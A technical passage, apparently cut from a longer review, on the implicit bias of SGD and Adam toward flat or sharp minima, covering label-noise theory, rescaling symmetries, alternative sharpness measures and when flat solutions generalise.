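Adam, which practitioners use far more often than plain SGD, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Li and colleagues prove that with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries.

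In Example B both measures are smallest at (1, 1), but they can disagree. One example is a model with two inputs and output u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂, trained on a single sample whose inputs and target all equal 1. The solutions form the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, where the diagonal Hessian entries are 8u₁² and 8u₂².

| Solution (u₁, u₂) | Trace (SGD) | Sum of square roots (Adam) | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
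| (1, 0) | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |
| (0.89, 0.45) | 8 | 3.79 | 0.8 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The trace is the same everywhere on the circle, so SGD has no tendency to drift along it. Adam's measure is lowest where one parameter is zero, so Adam tends towards a sparse solution, one that uses a single input. This is an advantage only if the true rule is also sparse. Li and colleagues tested a model of this kind on linear regression problems with few relevant inputs, and Adam recovered the true rule from less data than SGD needed. Adam did no better than SGD on matrix factorisation with several layers, probably because its measure does not favour low-rank matrices.

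The theorem assumes a smooth loss, bounded gradients and a solution set that is a smooth, bounded surface. The circle satisfies the last condition, but the unbounded curve of Example B does not. The theorem describes long training runs with noisy gradients. Cattaneo and others found in 2024 that, over shorter full-batch runs, Adam's usual settings can push towards higher sharpness.

### Noise that differs between outputs

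Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that SGD lowers the fluctuation of the gradients and has no preference for flatness as such. Lowering this fluctuation coincides with lowering the trace only under special conditions.

A network with two outputs is enough to separate the two. Suppose a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to copy its input. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the label noise has variance τ on the first output and 2 − τ on the second. One family of solutions multiplies the inputs by p and q in the first layer and by 1/p and 1/q in the second. Up to constant factors:

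- the Hessian trace is p² + q² + 1/p² + 1/q²;
- the gradient fluctuation is p² + q² + τ/p² + (2 − τ)/q².

The trace is smallest at p = q = 1, whatever the noise. The fluctuation is smallest at p = τ^¼ and q = (2 − τ)^¼, which is the same point only if τ = 1. When the first output has little noise, a large outgoing weight 1/p adds little fluctuation because only that output's small errors multiply it, while a small p reduces the gradients from the second output's large errors.

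| Noise variance τ | p | 1/p | Fluctuation relative to p = q = 1 | Trace relative to p = q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.71 | 25.5 |

As τ falls, the solution with the least fluctuation becomes sharper without limit, while a much flatter solution remains available.

Xu and colleagues solved the general case of linear networks with any depth D and any linear target. They took the formula with the average squared gradient as given and found its minimisers as η approaches zero, without analysing the path of SGD. All the minimisers have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting weights. The Hessian's trace lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance across outputs. The minimisers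 are the flattest solutions only when the noise is equal in all output directions.

If training always ends at the same trace, a run that starts below it will sharpen and one that starts above it will flatten. The direction of change then depends on the starting weights as much as on SGD, which helps explain why experiments have disagreed about whether training flattens or sharpens.

The paper's experiments also support the prediction beyond linear networks. In ReLU networks, recurrent networks and small transformers, the final trace rose as the label noise became more unequal, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. The rise levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to training runs that were too short to reach the sharpest solutions. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training stopped the sharpening,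 so batch noise was causing it. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise also sharpens language models, because common words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They did not test this explanation on a large language model.

*Learning the identity* (2026) ran SGD on almost the same problem as the table above, with noise variances from 0.1 down to 0.0001. The smallest singular value of the first layer settled near τ^¼ and the largest of the second near τ^−¼, and both were closer to these values at the smaller of two learning rates. So in this case the formula that Xu and colleagues took as given does describe where SGD ends. With no noise on one output, no finite solution minimises the fluctuation, because the first layer can always shrink further while the second grows.

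The two sides conflict less than their titles suggest. According to Xu and colleagues, the earlier proofs that label noise leads to flat solutions all assume a single output, so there can be no differences between outputs. Noise that differs between samples should matter in the same way, because the fluctuation weights each sample's gradient by that sample's noise. Huang and Deng also conclude that SGD typically favours flat regions but that unequal label noise can reverse this.

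The learning rate also limits how sharp the selected solution can be. In the last row of the table, the largest eigenvalue is about 101 if the loss is half the squared error, so gradient descent can settle there only at learning rates below about 0.02. *Learning the identity* used learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only small learning rates and that larger ones might suppress the sharpening. Nobody has yet combined the two effects to predict the sharpness of a practical network.

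### The rescaling objection

Interest in flat solutions comes mostly from the idea that they perform better on new data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed this in the 1990s because weights in a flat region need less precision and so describe a simpler model. In 2017 Keskar and others reported that training with small batches found flatter solutions, which also did better on test data.

Dinh, Pascanu, Bengio and Bengio objected in the same year that rescaling can change the sharpness without changing the function, as it does between (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) in Example B. A ReLU network that performs well on new data can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp with no change in its performance.

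The objection also applies to training. When label noise moves the weights of Example B from (2.04, 0.49) to (1, 1), the trace halves but the predictions stay the same for every input. Drift can improve predictions only if it follows directions that are flat for the training data but not for all inputs.

In Example A there are such directions. The outgoing weights (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1) both fit the samples at x = 1 and x = 2, but the second solution has a dip between −1 and 1. To compare them fairly, we can rescale every unit so that the trace is as small as possible:

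| Outgoing weights | Trace as given | Smallest trace after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 62 | 32.6 |
| (3, 0, −1) | 178 | 109.2 |

Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 would make the first solution much sharper than the second as given, so the raw traces cannot be used to rank them. Rescaling does not change the smallest trace each solution can reach, so these minimum values can be compared instead. By that measure, the solution with the dip is more than three times as sharp as the other. Rescaling can make a poor solution flatter, but only down to a level that depends on the function.

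### Sharpness measures that ignore symmetries

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, treats all parameter settings connected by a symmetry as one point and measures the Hessian trace in the resulting space. In Example B, this turns one branch of the solution curve into the single point u = vw = 1, where the loss (1 − u)² has curvature 2 for every v and w on that branch.

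Miyagawa connects this measure to new data in three steps, for networks with one output and a loss of half the mean squared error:

1. If a step of SGD near a solution does not increase the expected squared distance from it, the trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size. With η = 0.1, that is 20 for single samples and 2,000 for batches of 100.
2. A small trace means that the output changes slowly as the training inputs change.
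3. If new inputs lie close to training inputs, a function that changes slowly near the training inputs has a small error on the new ones too.

The second step works because a network depends on its input x only through the first layer's weighted sums. Let δ be the vector of the output's derivatives with respect to those sums. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights has length ‖δ‖·‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖δ‖ times the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch a vector. So if the weight gradient is small and x is not close to zero, the input gradient is small too.

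The constants in the second step depend on which first-layer weights represent the merged point, and the trace depends on how distance is measured in the merged space. The theory also leaves out parameter settings that a symmetry maps to themselves, such as those with two identical units, which spare units often produce. Miyagawa checked the first step on a ReLU network with ten hidden units, using 25 samples. Of the 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 satisfied the stability condition, and all 11 obeyed the bound.

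Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, divide the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights change. Rescaling transforms both matrices the same way, so its effect cancels. But the division requires a Fisher matrix with no zero eigenvalues, and every direction along a continuous symmetry produces one, so the definition fails for the networks it was meant for. With squared loss, the Hessian at a perfect fit is proportional to the Fisher matrix, so even if we ignored the zero eigenvalues, the trace of the ratio of the two matrices would only count the constrained directions.

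In practice, the paper keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the measure is only approximately independent of rescaling. Ahmed and colleagues report that this measure tracked test performance more reliably than the ordinary trace on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The theory also assumes that the covariance of SGD's noise equals η/B times the Fisher matrix. The paper's measurements supported the proportionality but not the constant η/B.

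### Flat solutions that fail

Flatness can be an unreliable guide even after symmetries are removed. The Hessian trace depends only on what the network does on the training samples. Suppose we add the unit 1,000·ReLU(x − 3) to any solution of Example A. The unit is inactive at the training inputs x = 1 and x = 2, so the derivatives of the training outputs with respect to its weights are all zero, and the loss and trace don't change. But it raises the output at x = 4 by 1,000. If the original solution was the flattest, the new one is equally flat.

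Flat solutions can also generalise badly without silent units, and *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) describes two examples. Wen and others (2023) found that ReLU networks with biases can be as flat as possible and still perform badly on an XOR problem whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. Every such input is a corner of a cube, so a single unit can respond to one training sample and no other. Schliserman and others (2025) constructed a convex problem with inputs of zeros and ones in which a flattest solution fails on new data. In large experiments, Andriushchenko and others (2023) found that the correlation between flatness and test performance depends on the model.

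### When the flattest solutions do generalise

Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for more natural data. Each input is a list of d random Gaussian numbers, and the targets depend on only a few directions in the input space. The network has one hidden layer, and its activation satisfies σ(cz) = c^k·σ(z) for every positive c, with k = 1 for ReLU and k = 2 for squaring units. The number of samples N equals d, and sharpness is defined as the smallest Hessian trace that rescaling can achieve.

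The first theorem concerns bad solutions, whose incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter. Such networks can still fit the training data if they have enough units, but however they are rescaled, they remain sharper than the flattest possible solution by a factor of roughly N^(k/(k+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For N = 10,000 samples, that factor is about 100 with ReLU units (k = 1) and 460 with squaring units (k = 2).

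The gap arises because fixing the incoming weights leaves a linear problem for the outgoing ones. If the hidden units respond to the wrong directions, their outputs are almost unrelated to the targets, and only large outgoing weights can fit them. When the incoming weight vectors have length 1, the smallest trace after rescaling grows with the size of the outgoing weights, so a fit that needs large outgoing weights is sharp.

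The second theorem gives conditions under which flat solutions do well. It requires m ≥ 2N hidden units and targets that a network of the same kind can represent almost exactly. It covers solutions in which every outgoing weight is at most of order 1/m when the incoming weight vectors have length 1, so that the output is spread over many units. These solutions are as flat as possible up to a constant factor, and their error on new data shrinks as a power of N. The label noise must also shrink, with a standard deviation that falls faster than 1/N when m = 2N. The theorem therefore does not cover data with a fixed amount of noise, which would make good and bad solutions about equally sharp.

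The theorems hold with high probability for one network, not for all networks at once, so they may not apply to weights that training chooses after seeing the data. With ReLU, when N is no larger than d, some unit is almost certainly silent on all the samples, as in the example with 1,000·ReLU(x − 3), and its outgoing weight can take any value without raising the trace. Flatness alone therefore cannot guarantee good predictions for ReLU networks, even in this setting. Leaky ReLU has no silent units, so it avoids this particular failure.

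The experiments in the paper had 100 inputs, 500 samples and 5,000 hidden units. For each of 25 degrees of alignment between the incoming weights and the true directions, Vardhan and colleagues computed the flattest outgoing weights that fit the data and measured the error on 1,500 new samples:

| Targets | Activation | Did the flattest solution predict well? |
|---|---|---|
| One relevant direction | Leaky ReLU, squaring units | Yes |
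| One relevant direction | ReLU | No |
| Sum of functions of five directions | All three | Yes |
| Linear function of one direction | ReLU | Yes |
| Function of half of all directions | ReLU | No |

In the last case, one hidden layer cannot approximate the target well, so the theorem's conditions fail. For the single ReLU direction, badly aligned units fitted the data with small outgoing weights, so the solution was flat but wrong.

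None of these networks was trained with gradient descent. The incoming weights were chosen in advance, and the outgoing weights were found by convex optimisation. The results therefore don't show whether SGD or Adam would reach the flattest solutions in this setting. Vardhan and colleagues note that even methods designed to seek flat regions, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, have been proved to reach the flattest solution only in specific models. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights.
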